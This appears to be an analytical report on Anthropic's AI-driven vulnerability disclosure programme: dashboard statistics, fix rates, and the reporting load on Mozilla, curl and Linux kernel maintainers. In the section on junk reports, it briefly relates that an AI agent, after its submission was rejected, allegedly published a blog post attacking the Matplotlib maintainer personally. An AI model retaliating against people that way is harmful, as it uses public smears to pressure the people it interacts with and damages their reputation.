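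A Hacker News user called sfink, who fixed some of the bugs, said the reports were better than the ones Firefox usually gets from fuzzing, which sfink already considered very good. The test cases were as short as possible and had comments explaining each part. sfink found Claude's explanations of the bugs about 80% right and the rest plausible but "totally off base". These errors did little harm, because an engineer can run the test case to see which parts of the explanation are correct.

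The patches were less useful. Claude had changed only what the reported bug required, and sfink ended up writing new patches. Ben Asher and colleagues also noted that Mozilla had patched the vulnerabilities independently. sfink suspected that Claude's patches mainly helped by improving the reports, since a patch that stops the crash suggests that the explanation behind it is roughly correct. If this holds for other projects, a proposed patch saves a maintainer some of the diagnosis but not necessarily the work of writing and testing the fix.

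Some reports still took a lot of work to assess. Anthropic had found a few of the bugs in the JavaScript shell, a small program that runs the engine without the browser. The shell has testing functions that can put the engine into states that no web page could cause. One Firefox engineer spent several days on such a case before establishing that it was "just barely impossible" in the real browser, although it had been possible until recently. The team fixed the underlying bug anyway. A report like this would be hard for any project to dismiss quickly, and Mozilla had staff who could spend days on it.

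### Why bulk reporting was workable

The test cases did the most to keep the work manageable. Hacker News user mozdeco, who works at Mozilla, wrote that reports based only on reading the code are very time-consuming to check and often wrong. Another engineer on the project thought this was why curl had fared so badly with AI-generated reports. With a test case, a maintainer can finish the first step in minutes and automate part of it. Providing test cases is also the one condition that the finder can meet without the project's help.

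Mozilla had the staff to handle the results. It already had people who ran fuzzers, removed duplicate reports and rated bugs, and throughout 2025 it had shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month. It could also take engineers off other work when the number of bugs rose, an option that a volunteer with a day job doesn't have. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, including 271 that it had found with Claude Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla ran that search itself, so these were not reports from Anthropic, but its engineers still had to triage and fix every one. More than 100 people contributed code. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, told other teams that they might need to "reprioritize everything else" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

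Mozilla and Anthropic had also agreed on where to send reports and what to send. Mozilla restricts access to security bugs in Bugzilla until most users have received the update. It explained its triage process to Anthropic and helped it work out which test cases were worth sending. A small project can arrange some of this with little effort, by turning on private reporting at GitHub and telling a finder how many reports it wants. Anthropic now sends some other projects unvetted reports at their request, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). But someone at the project has to talk to the finder, preferably before reports arrive in bulk.

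Fast releases also helped. In February, Firefox published a new version every four weeks, with smaller releases in between when necessary, and most copies update themselves. This makes fixing 22 vulnerabilities at once much safer than at a project that releases as rarely as OpenSC, because attackers have less time to use the public fixes before users update. Mozilla moved to a two-week cycle on 1 September, after needing as many as six extra releases for a single version, as it explained in *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). But even Firefox relies on volunteers to help answer users' questions, which rise by about 30% in the first ten days after a release, and Mozilla warned that the faster pace could burn these volunteers out.

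A project run by one or two volunteers usually has no staff to reassign and no release due within weeks. It may have a private channel, but perhaps not one where it can test a fix, and it has good test cases only if the finder supplies them. Anthropic could therefore overwhelm such a project even with reports as good as those Mozilla received. If each of the 112 reports took an hour to check and fix, which is optimistic, a full-time engineer would need almost three weeks. A volunteer with five free hours a week would need more than five months, which is longer than a 90-day deadline allows.

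## The public ledger, from candidate flaws to fixes

Anthropic first published a running count of its reports on 22 May 2026, three and a half months after the February announcement, on a web page it calls its coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard. By then it was mostly using a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April it had launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to that model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic was also using the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

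The dashboard covers only Anthropic's own scanning, not its partners'. In May, Anthropic wrote that its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot measure what the partners find and quietly fix in their own products.

### How a finding reaches a maintainer

Every finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produces, before triage. A candidate may be a serious flaw, a harmless crash or a misunderstanding, so headlines that call all candidates vulnerabilities are wrong.

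Anthropic can pass a candidate to one of six outside security firms, which triages the finding and, if the flaw is real, writes the report for the maintainer. One of these firms, Trail of Bits, handled the later Ghostscript and OpenSC reports. Another, Ada Logics, reported a flaw in the image-processing software GraphicsMagick, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5BD488PV · graphicsmagick/graphicsmagick* (2026). The other route is direct disclosure, in which Anthropic sends the finding to the maintainer without this outside check.

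Anthropic then counts the maintainers who have replied, the flaws that have a patch, and the CVE and GHSA numbers issued. It calls a finding "disclosed" as soon as the maintainer has the report, even if the flaw isn't public. This use of the word is confusing, and Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explained it on the oss-security list the day after the launch.

The ledger sits below the totals and has one line for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first, a line contains only a date and a hash, the kind of fingerprint that also appears on the finding cards. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, severity ratings and date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

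### What the hashes prove

Anthropic makes a hash by putting the details of a finding into a small text file and running the file through a public formula called SHA-3-512, which produces a string of 128 characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing one letter produces a completely different one, and there is no publicly known practical way to recover the file from the string. Anthropic can therefore publish the string immediately and the file months later. Readers can then download the file from the finding's card and check that it produces the string in the ledger.

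The file has fields for the project, the title, the flaw's location, a description, steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm, and a hash of the input that triggers the flaw. Anthropic may leave fields empty, which weakens the scheme a lot. For the Ghostscript flaw that Trail of Bits reported in April, Anthropic left the description, the location and the technical details blank, so the file's hash protects the title and the ratings but very little else. The firm's detailed letter is on the card, but the hash doesn't cover it.

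The commitment date in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared there, so anyone who wants to prove when Anthropic knew about a flaw needs an old copy of the ledger.

Anthropic does not delete hashes, even when they reveal its mistakes. It listed one flaw in Ghost, an open-source publishing system, twice and later merged the two entries. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · tryghost/ghost* (2026) still has the original hash, with a note about the merger.

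### The totals from May to November

The table compares three snapshots. The May and November totals are from Anthropic. The August totals are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) by Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher who has followed the numbers since April. Garrity counted 2,096 ledger entries as disclosed and 202 as fixed, or about 2,300 reports in total. The 27 fixed entries for May come from his earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026).

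| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| True positive rate | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Reported after a firm's review | 467 | – | 1,862 |
| Reported by direct disclosure | 1,129 | – | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | – | 680 |
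| Acknowledged by maintainer | 1,451 | – | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported | 6.1% | about 18% | 12.4% |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The November totals were still the ones that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) cited on 30 November.

Between May and late August, the outside firms reviewed 3,108 candidates, nearly as many as the 3,134 new ones Claude produced. In the next ten weeks, they reviewed 1,368 while Claude produced 11,813. Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check the findings in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

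There is a second backlog, of findings the firms have confirmed but nobody has reported by their route. It grew from 1,259 in May to 4,147 in November. Some of these don't need a report because somebody else has already sent one, but Anthropic admits that many are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

Maintainers also reply less often. They had acknowledged 91% of the reports in May and 71% in November. The May figure was likely to be high because most of those reports had gone to people who had asked for them. The cards for CGIF and OpenSC also suggest that Anthropic sometimes records a reply long after the maintainer has fixed the flaw.

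### Why the patched share is not a fix rate

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6.1% in May to about 18% in late August, then fell to 12.4% in November because Anthropic sent roughly 2,800 more reports in ten weeks. Maintainers' pace hardly changed, at a little over three patches a day both before and after August.

A proper fix rate would be the share of reports patched within a set time, such as 90 days of being reported. The totals aren't detailed enough to calculate this, but they do give a rough upper limit. By 2 November, every report from the May snapshot was more than five months old. If all 629 patches belonged to those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have patched 39% of them. Some of the patches surely belong to later reports, which lowers the figure, while some of the May reports were probably duplicates, which raises it. Even so, Anthropic probably knew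 of no patch for a large share of its May reports.

The share could never reach 100%, because direct reports may be false alarms and maintainers may reasonably decline to fix a flaw that no attacker can reach. Anthropic also counts a patch whether or not the maintainer replied, so the count may include fixes that maintainers made for other reasons. It misses fixes that a project makes without an advisory if Claude doesn't notice them when it scans for them.

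The share also depends on how Anthropic counts duplicates. Before the November update, Anthropic discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings, and it stopped counting them. The ledger now has 1,654 entries marked as duplicates. If Anthropic had reported all of these and still counted them, the November share would be about 9%.

Averages over all reports also don't show which bugs maintainers choose to fix first. By May, they had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 findings that Anthropic estimated to be of high or critical severity, and 22 (2%) of the other 1,066. Anthropic added that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include bugs that already have a patch, so it leaves out the 86% of high or critical findings that were still unpatched.

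### Anthropic's three reasons and Schneier's suspicion

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still early in the 90-day window, so it expected many more patches soon. It was probably undercounting patches, because some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory. And it conceded that its reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", even at what it considered a slow pace. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

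The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, considered it strange that Anthropic had found so many vulnerabilities and that almost none had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details.

The small number of patches is less mysterious than Schneier thought, because Anthropic had reported only 7% of its candidates to maintainers. Most of those reports were also recent and concerned less serious flaws. By November, however, Anthropic's first reason was much weaker for the May reports, whose 90 days were long over. Its third reason has held up best, since Anthropic sent more than six new reports for every new patch between May and November.

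Schneier's argument about trust was stronger. When he wrote, outsiders could look up 27 fixed findings out of 23,019 candidates. Anthropic has a good reason to hide unfixed flaws, but readers then can't check whether its totals are right.

### 217 fixed or 629 patched

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), again by Garrity, gave a much lower number of fixes, 217, which was only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026) reported the count for Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* and received no comment from Anthropic before publication.

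Both numbers come from Anthropic. KIberblick checked them and found that 629 is the dashboard's total of findings with a patch, while 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed". Garrity's counts for all five statuses add up to the 7,349 entries in the ledger:

| Status on 2 November | Entries | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 4,866 | the maintainer has the report |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | same flaw as another of Anthropic's findings |
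| Withdrawn | 419 | retracted, already known, or entered again after an edit |
| Fixed | 217 | patched and marked as such |
| Pre-disclosure | 193 | Anthropic has not yet sent the report |

The disclosed and fixed entries total 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. The 412 patched findings without the status "fixed" must therefore be mostly among the 4,866 disclosed ones. These sums may also explain why the ledger's "disclosed" filter seemed to return too many entries, which VulnCheck suspected was a bug. The filter probably includes the fixed entries too.

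Anthropic seems to mark an entry as fixed only when it reveals the finding. Garrity could match the 202 fixed entries in September to 113 projects, so Anthropic must have named those projects already. Anthropic's policy in 2026 was generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing the full details. This delay explains only some of the gap between patched findings and entries marked as fixed. Maintainers had patched 421 findings by late August, but only 217 were marked as fixed ten weeks later, so at least 204 had waited well over 45 days. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, as Garrity has complained, and it seems to have fallen behind.

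VulnCheck was therefore wrong to conclude that fixes had stalled. Maintainers patched 208 findings in roughly the same period in which VulnCheck counted 15 new fixes, a gap that reflects how slowly Anthropic updated the ledger. The public record is still thin, as VulnCheck said, because outsiders can look up only about a third of the patches Anthropic counts.

The 4,866 disclosed findings are 13% of all 37,966 candidates and 92% of the 5,276 that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. Poireault mistakenly described them as almost 13% of the 5,276. Most of the ledger's 7,349 entries contain only a hash, a few dates and some ratings, but VulnCheck described them all as "made public". KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its own products at the end of its post. KIberblick runs a rival bug-finding service, so it isn't neutral either, but anyone can check its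 arithmetic.

### Duplicates and the 94.2%

Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that it had itself listed twice. If somebody else had already reported the flaw, Anthropic marks the entry "withdrawn". Garrity understood duplicates differently, and treated their jump from two in September to more than 1,600 in November as proof of his warning that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else finds and fixes the same flaw.

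The jump is therefore poor evidence of rediscovery. Many of the duplicates were findings Anthropic had already reported, so maintainers had received reports of the same flaw more than once, and Anthropic's earlier totals were too high. Garrity's other work offers better evidence of rediscovery. In June he mentioned a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another organisation, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. In September he identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

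VulnCheck also questioned the true positive rate, which rose to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. The rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of all candidates. A firm counts a finding as a true positive if the flaw is real, even when the maintainers already know about it or will never fix it. The rate therefore shows how rarely Claude reported a nonexistent flaw among the reviewed findings, but not how often maintainers received a report of a new flaw worth fixing, which is what most of them would want to know.

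### Reports without an outside check

By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) had gone out by direct disclosure. Yet Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that every report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed".

The two statements are hard to reconcile, but 63% is only an upper limit on the share of reports that nobody had checked. No outside firm reviewed the directly disclosed findings, but someone at Anthropic may have. For example, Anthropic's staff validated the CGIF flaw before reporting it, though no firm had rated it. Most direct reports probably had no such check. In May, Anthropic called all 1,129 of them "unvetted", and according to Poireault, by 8 October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. That is about 1,700 more than the number of direct reports on the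 November dashboard. The difference is close to the number of duplicates, so most of the duplicates seem to have been sent this way.

Sending unchecked findings is reasonable when maintainers want them. Mozilla asked for them and was pleased with the result. But Anthropic has changed its description of who receives them. On the May dashboard, the label for direct reports included "at their request". By November the phrase was gone, and Anthropic wrote that direct disclosure "also happens" when maintainers ask for findings without triage. The "also" implies that some maintainers received such reports without asking.

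Anthropic could make the policy accurate by stating how many reports a person has checked. Instead, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) excludes findings without human review from its new rules, so whether a person has reviewed a report will soon affect deadlines as well.

Direct reports can involve serious flaws. As of May, Claude had rated only 175 of the 1,129 as high or critical, but one of the most dangerous flaws in the ledger seems to have reached its maintainers without an outside firm. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* (2026) describes how an attacker could read anything in a Ghost website's database using only a key that Ghost includes in the code of its public web pages. Claude and the maintainers both rated the flaw critical. Of the 442 CVEs crediting Anthropic that VulnCheck has tracked, it is one of only two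 that attackers are known to have used.

### How serious the flaws were

Anthropic's two comparisons of Claude's severity ratings with human ones give quite different impressions.

By May, people had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but downgraded about three in ten of those to medium or low, which left 1,094 rated high or critical. Anthropic used these results to predict that the 6,202 candidates Claude had rated high or critical by then would yield nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity. This assumes that the unchecked candidates are as likely as the checked ones to be real flaws of that severity.

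The November comparison covers 1,868 findings that outside firms had rated. The firms' ratings matched Claude's exactly in 88.0% of cases and were within one step in 97.9%. When Claude had rated a finding high or critical, the firms now agreed 96% of the time.

Claude may have improved, but much of the difference probably comes from the choice of findings. The November comparison includes only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic reports the serious ones first. A flaw that Claude called critical and a firm called low is therefore less likely to appear in it. The firms also disagreed with Claude far more often about the top rating, accepting only 170 of 302 "critical" ratings. They lowered most of the rest by one step, as Ada Logics did with the GraphicsMagick flaw. Across all severities, when a firm and Claude disagreed, the firm chose the lower rating three times out of four.

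Maintainers gave much lower severity ratings. In September, Garrity looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude had called 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers usually publish a rating only when they write an advisory, so this sample probably leaves out the flaws they considered least important. Anthropic explains that projects have their own severity rules and that the outside firms take these into account. The samples differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the firms' ratings still look much closer to Claude's than to the maintainers', which gives maintainers good reason to check a "high" rating on one of these reports.

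Garrity has asked Anthropic since June to publish the CVSS metrics behind each rating. These are the separate judgements that make up the usual severity score, such as whether an attacker needs physical access. With them, a maintainer could see which judgements Claude got wrong. In the November ledger, Anthropic still gave each rating as a single word.

### What is missing from the ledger

Anthropic has fixed some of the gaps that Garrity found. In June he noticed that the ledger was missing CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and the only CVE that Anthropic had named when it launched Glasswing. He also found that the ledger showed CVE numbers for only 14 of the published findings, although all of them had been assigned one. In September he found 70 CVEs in one list and 82 in another. By November the ledger included the FreeBSD flaw and the missing CVE number for Ghost.

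The 1,868 findings in Anthropic's severity comparison are those in the ledger that a firm has reviewed and rated, but the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, over 4,100 more. Some of the others may be among the 2,266 ledger entries that readers cannot identify because Anthropic has withdrawn them, marked them as duplicates or not yet reported them. Even if all 2,266 are confirmed flaws, nearly 1,900 more appear to be missing from the ledger. Anthropic commits itself only to findings it has reported or plans to report, so the ledger does not include every flaw the company knows about.

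### Whether anyone can identify the original 500

The dashboard has no separate total for the 500 flaws from February, but it probably includes some of them. In May it covered only findings by Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since expanded it to cover several Claude models and findings from 1 November 2025 onwards, a period that includes the search with Opus 4.6.

The model names on the cards are too unreliable to pick out the 500. The CGIF card names Mythos Preview, but the report dates from January and, according to the May dashboard, Anthropic began using that model for this work in February. The Ghost card lacks the line that names the model on other cards. The hashes don't help either, because the file behind each hash has no field for the model.

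Filtering the ledger for findings discovered before 5 February doesn't work much better. For the OpenSC configuration-file flaw, Anthropic left the discovery date in the hashed file empty. The earliest date it recorded there is 29 March, when it created the record, 26 days after it reported the flaw. Other findings from the winter may also have a date in late March and look as if they came from a later search.

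Severity doesn't narrow the search enough either. The 500 were all supposed to be high-severity, but so are more than a thousand later findings. Anthropic's own reviewers checked the 500 at first, so many of those reports probably count as direct disclosures, a category that also includes thousands of reports nobody had checked.

The public CVE catalogue shows only a small part of what happened to the 500-plus vulnerabilities. In April, VulnCheck searched it for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 entries. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own products, and 40 credited its researchers or people working with them. Even if all 40 were among the 500, which is very unlikely, they would make up 8% of the total.

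Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing 500 hashes on 5 February. The hashes would have revealed nothing to attackers, and readers could now match each one to its card as Anthropic publishes the cards. The ledger dates only from May. Anthropic now plans to add overdue high- and critical-severity reports to the dashboard from mid-December, which will name more projects. Readers will still need Anthropic to say which findings belonged to the 500.

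Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate how many of the 500 have a patch. Maintainers have probably fixed a larger share of them than the programme-wide 12.4%, because the 500 are older than most of the reports behind that figure, and people had checked them and judged them serious.

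## The work the reports made for volunteer projects

Anthropic's dashboard counts reports but not the hours maintainers spend on them. A finding that a maintainer can dismiss in ten minutes counts the same as one that takes a whole weekend. The hours matter more to a volunteer, and the best evidence about them comes from maintainers who have described how they spend their weeks.

### What one valid report demands

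Even a correct report leaves the maintainer with most of the work. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, a blog post from late May 2026, went through what he does with each report sent to curl. With two tasks added that many projects also have, backporting and the release itself, the list looks like this:

1. Reproduce the flaw on a current version of the code. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, that project's rules for reporters, a significant part of reports describe bugs that the developers have already fixed.
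2. Judge how serious it is, which means working out who could trigger the flaw and what they would gain.
3. Find the cause, and also the old change that introduced it, because users need to know which versions have the flaw.
4. Write a fix and test it.
5. Backport the fix, meaning adapt it to older versions that the project still supports.
6. Publish a release.
7. Write an advisory and arrange a CVE number.

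Meanwhile the maintainer has to answer the finder's messages and reach agreement with colleagues. A good report helps with some of this, as Mozilla's engineers found, but an outsider can't decide for the project how serious a flaw is or publish the project's release.

Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that each report takes two to eight hours of "unbudgeted, unallocated time." A reader who commented on Stenberg's post estimated that review and triage alone take 30 to 90 minutes. Both figures are rough, and a flaw in a small image library will usually take less time than one in an operating system.

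Robinson also said that a popular open-source project used to receive two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. By early 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once.

### Junk, other people's findings and Anthropic's reports

Most of those hundreds of reports did not come from Anthropic. Complaints about "AI reports" can refer to three different things, and people can easily blame Anthropic for all three.

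Some reports are worthless, and Robinson noted that many submitters could not answer follow-up questions about the flaws they claimed to have found. Axios blamed part of the increase on OpenClaw, a free program that lets almost anyone set up an AI agent to search projects for bugs and send reports on its own. Some agents also caused trouble after maintainers rejected their work. When Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the plotting library Matplotlib, turned down one agent's submission, the agent allegedly published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of "ego and insecurity". The Axios story does not connect Anthropic's reporting programme to these submissions.

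Other reports are correct and come from independent researchers and security companies that use AI. Some presumably use Claude, since Anthropic sells access to it, so Claude can add to a maintainer's work even when Anthropic has sent no reports.

The third kind of report comes from Anthropic or its contractors. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes one large batch in detail, so curl is a useful case for comparing all three kinds.

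### How curl went from junk to overload

The flood of junk reports that Stenberg had described at FOSDEM ended soon after curl closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. Stenberg (2026) recalled in *High-Quality Chaos* that the project tried taking reports through GitHub, found that this didn't work well enough, and in March returned to HackerOne, a platform for managing vulnerability reports, without offering money.

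The reports were much better from then on. In early April the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that the "AI slop tsunami" had become a "plain security report tsunami". Stenberg was spending hours a day on these reports.

The end of the bounty may have discouraged people who were only after the money, but better models probably did more to improve the reports. The Linux kernel's developers noticed the same improvement at about the same time. When a social media user called hanno (2026) wrote in March that AI tools seemed to have become good at finding vulnerabilities, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's leading maintainers, replied "It is real". Anthropic has cited the CyberGym benchmark, on which models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

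Even as the reports improved, most did not describe vulnerabilities. In *Daniel's week*, a regular email to curl's followers, Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports in the week before 11 April, and the team confirmed one. Many of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Such reports are harder to deal with than one about an invented function, because the maintainer has to understand the problem before deciding that it isn't a security problem.

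By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on them, and that having a list of possible security problems he had no control over took "a mental toll". His wife had told him for the first time that she was concerned about his working hours. He was also concerned about his teammates, and thought he might have to work less.

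Stenberg has worked on curl full time since 2019, and customers with support contracts help pay for his work, so he isn't a volunteer in the usual sense. He typically works 50 hours a week, plus a few more late at night. He also has a team. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five maintainers came to the project's annual meeting in Prague that month. A project with one unpaid maintainer would have struggled much sooner.

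Anthropic was at most a small direct cause of this overload. Stenberg did not name the company as a source of the flood, which he dated to March, about two months before curl received its first analysis from Claude Mythos Preview. Engineers at the security company Aisle have contributed far more. They found 35 published curl CVEs, more than any other group or person, and Stenberg had "nothing but positive experiences" working with them.

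The June release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for a single update. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* described them as the result of a community effort that followed the Mythos Preview finding in May. The publicity may have attracted more researchers, but the number of reports was already rising.

### A month without reports

The curl team then accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, wrote that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved. They reviewed waiting contributions, improved the documentation and worked on parts of the code they had neglected because security reports "sucked all the air out the room".

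While maintainers are handling reports, they aren't doing the other work that keeps a project healthy, including work that might prevent the next vulnerability. Patch counts don't measure this lost work. The pause had few visible drawbacks. One person sent a report by private email anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. He conceded that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything.

The relief didn't last, and from 26 October curl required finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, keeping only the more serious ones private. Stenberg wrote that the volume of reports was the only reason for the change and that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. He hoped public reports would bring in more people to assess the flaws and check the fixes. He admitted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit unfixed flaws.

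The curl team had considered dismissing all low-severity reports. But the CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, somebody else can assign one. A project therefore can't simply decide to do less of this work, although Stenberg intended to be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

### What curl's maintainers thought of Anthropic's findings

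Stenberg has described three sets of findings from Anthropic's models, and his opinion of them varied a lot.

The earliest came on 6 May. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg had accepted but never received it. Someone else with access scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code for him instead, so the report did not come from Anthropic. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Several members of curl's security team spent hours reviewing them and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and the other was an ordinary bug.

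Stenberg thought the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. He liked the rest of the analysis better, which explained about twenty ordinary bugs very well and had hardly any false positives. He also noted that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were gone by the time Mythos Preview searched the code.

In September, Anthropic sent curl a much more important report. Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, had found a use-after-free in the way curl uploads data over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. If a malicious server interrupts the upload at the right moment, it may be able to run its own code on the user's computer. An attack needs an upload of roughly the right size and a favourable arrangement of memory, so Stenberg thought a crash was far more likely than a takeover. Even so, curl rated the flaw high severity, for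 the first time since October 2023.

The report arrived on 15 September, and the team confirmed it within hours. They brought the next release forward by two weeks and published it on 14 October, with fixes for this flaw and 21 others. Stenberg called the report and its test environment "awesome" and urged people to read them.

Stenberg was less happy with the batch that arrived on 5 November. A curl maintainer, Max Dymond, had enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scheme for projects that want its findings without human review. An automated email then delivered 45 suspected vulnerabilities and another 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner had rated one of the 45 medium and the rest low. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

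| Verdict on the 45 suspected vulnerabilities | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner was right that something needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases, an excellent rate for a bug finder. But it called so many ordinary bugs vulnerabilities that, as a source of security reports, it did worse than curl's other reporters in 2026. Curl had recently raised its own threshold, which explains part of the difference.

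Stenberg also complained about the length of the reports. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the text and write the fix. When he wrote about the batch, eleven of the bugs were still open, and the team had not yet looked at the 23 findings that Anthropic had called ordinary bugs. Most of the problems were theoretical, in that no user had run into them. If later batches were equally trivial, he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part.

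Stenberg acknowledged that curl had asked for the reports and that somebody else would probably have found the same flaws. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as built for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, but the curl team had changed its whole reporting policy that same month because it was struggling to keep up.

curl's public vulnerability data also credit Anthropic and "Luna with Claude" with finding a flaw that could make curl send out the contents of memory beyond the end of a buffer, so Stenberg's three accounts do not cover everything. But compared with the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed between January and November, the known findings from Anthropic are few. Until the November batch they caused little of the project's total work.

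### The Linux kernel and its duplicates

The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has many paid developers, but a fairly small group handles the reports sent to its private security list. Willy Tarreau, who works on that list and leads development of the network software HAProxy, described the rise in reports in a comment that Willison republished in April. He said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week over the past year, with AI slop accounting for the increase. Since the beginning of 2026, it had been getting five to ten a day.

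Even five reports each working day would be 25 a week, about ten times the level two years before. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. The team also began to see duplicate reports every day, in which two people had found the same bug with similar tools. Tarreau said this had never happened before.

On 17 May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, complained about these duplicates in his weekly message. He called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026). People reporting bugs could not see what others had already sent because the list is private. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* (2026) reported that maintainers spent their time sorting out duplicates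 and pointing people to fixes that were already weeks old.

A duplicate report takes less work than a report of a new flaw, because nobody needs to write a second fix. But somebody still has to read it closely enough to recognise it as a duplicate, and two tools may describe the same bug in different words.

The kernel's developers responded with new rules. Anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must now treat it as public because, in the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at the same time, "often on the same day". The reporter should still keep the test case private and send it only if a maintainer asks. The team thinks that making the bug public loses little secrecy, and it lets other finders see that somebody has already reported it.

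Under the rules, a report should also be a short plain-text message with the important facts first, a test case that the reporter has tried, a tested fix and no speculation about consequences. Separate issues should normally go in separate messages, because maintainers will not all work on them at the same time. The kernel's developers advise reporters to leave some unimportant flaws alone, such as those in drivers for very old hardware that hardly anyone uses. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, justified the section on AI by explaining that unverified reports waste maintainers' time, while reports are usually good enough if the finder has checked both the issue and the fix.

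Someone involved in the kernel's rules made a similar point to Stenberg in a comment under *The pressure*, arguing that AI-written reports are hard to put aside because they sound convincing and begin with alarming consequences, while the unlikely conditions those consequences require come later. This makes a minor bug seem urgent until somebody has read the whole report.

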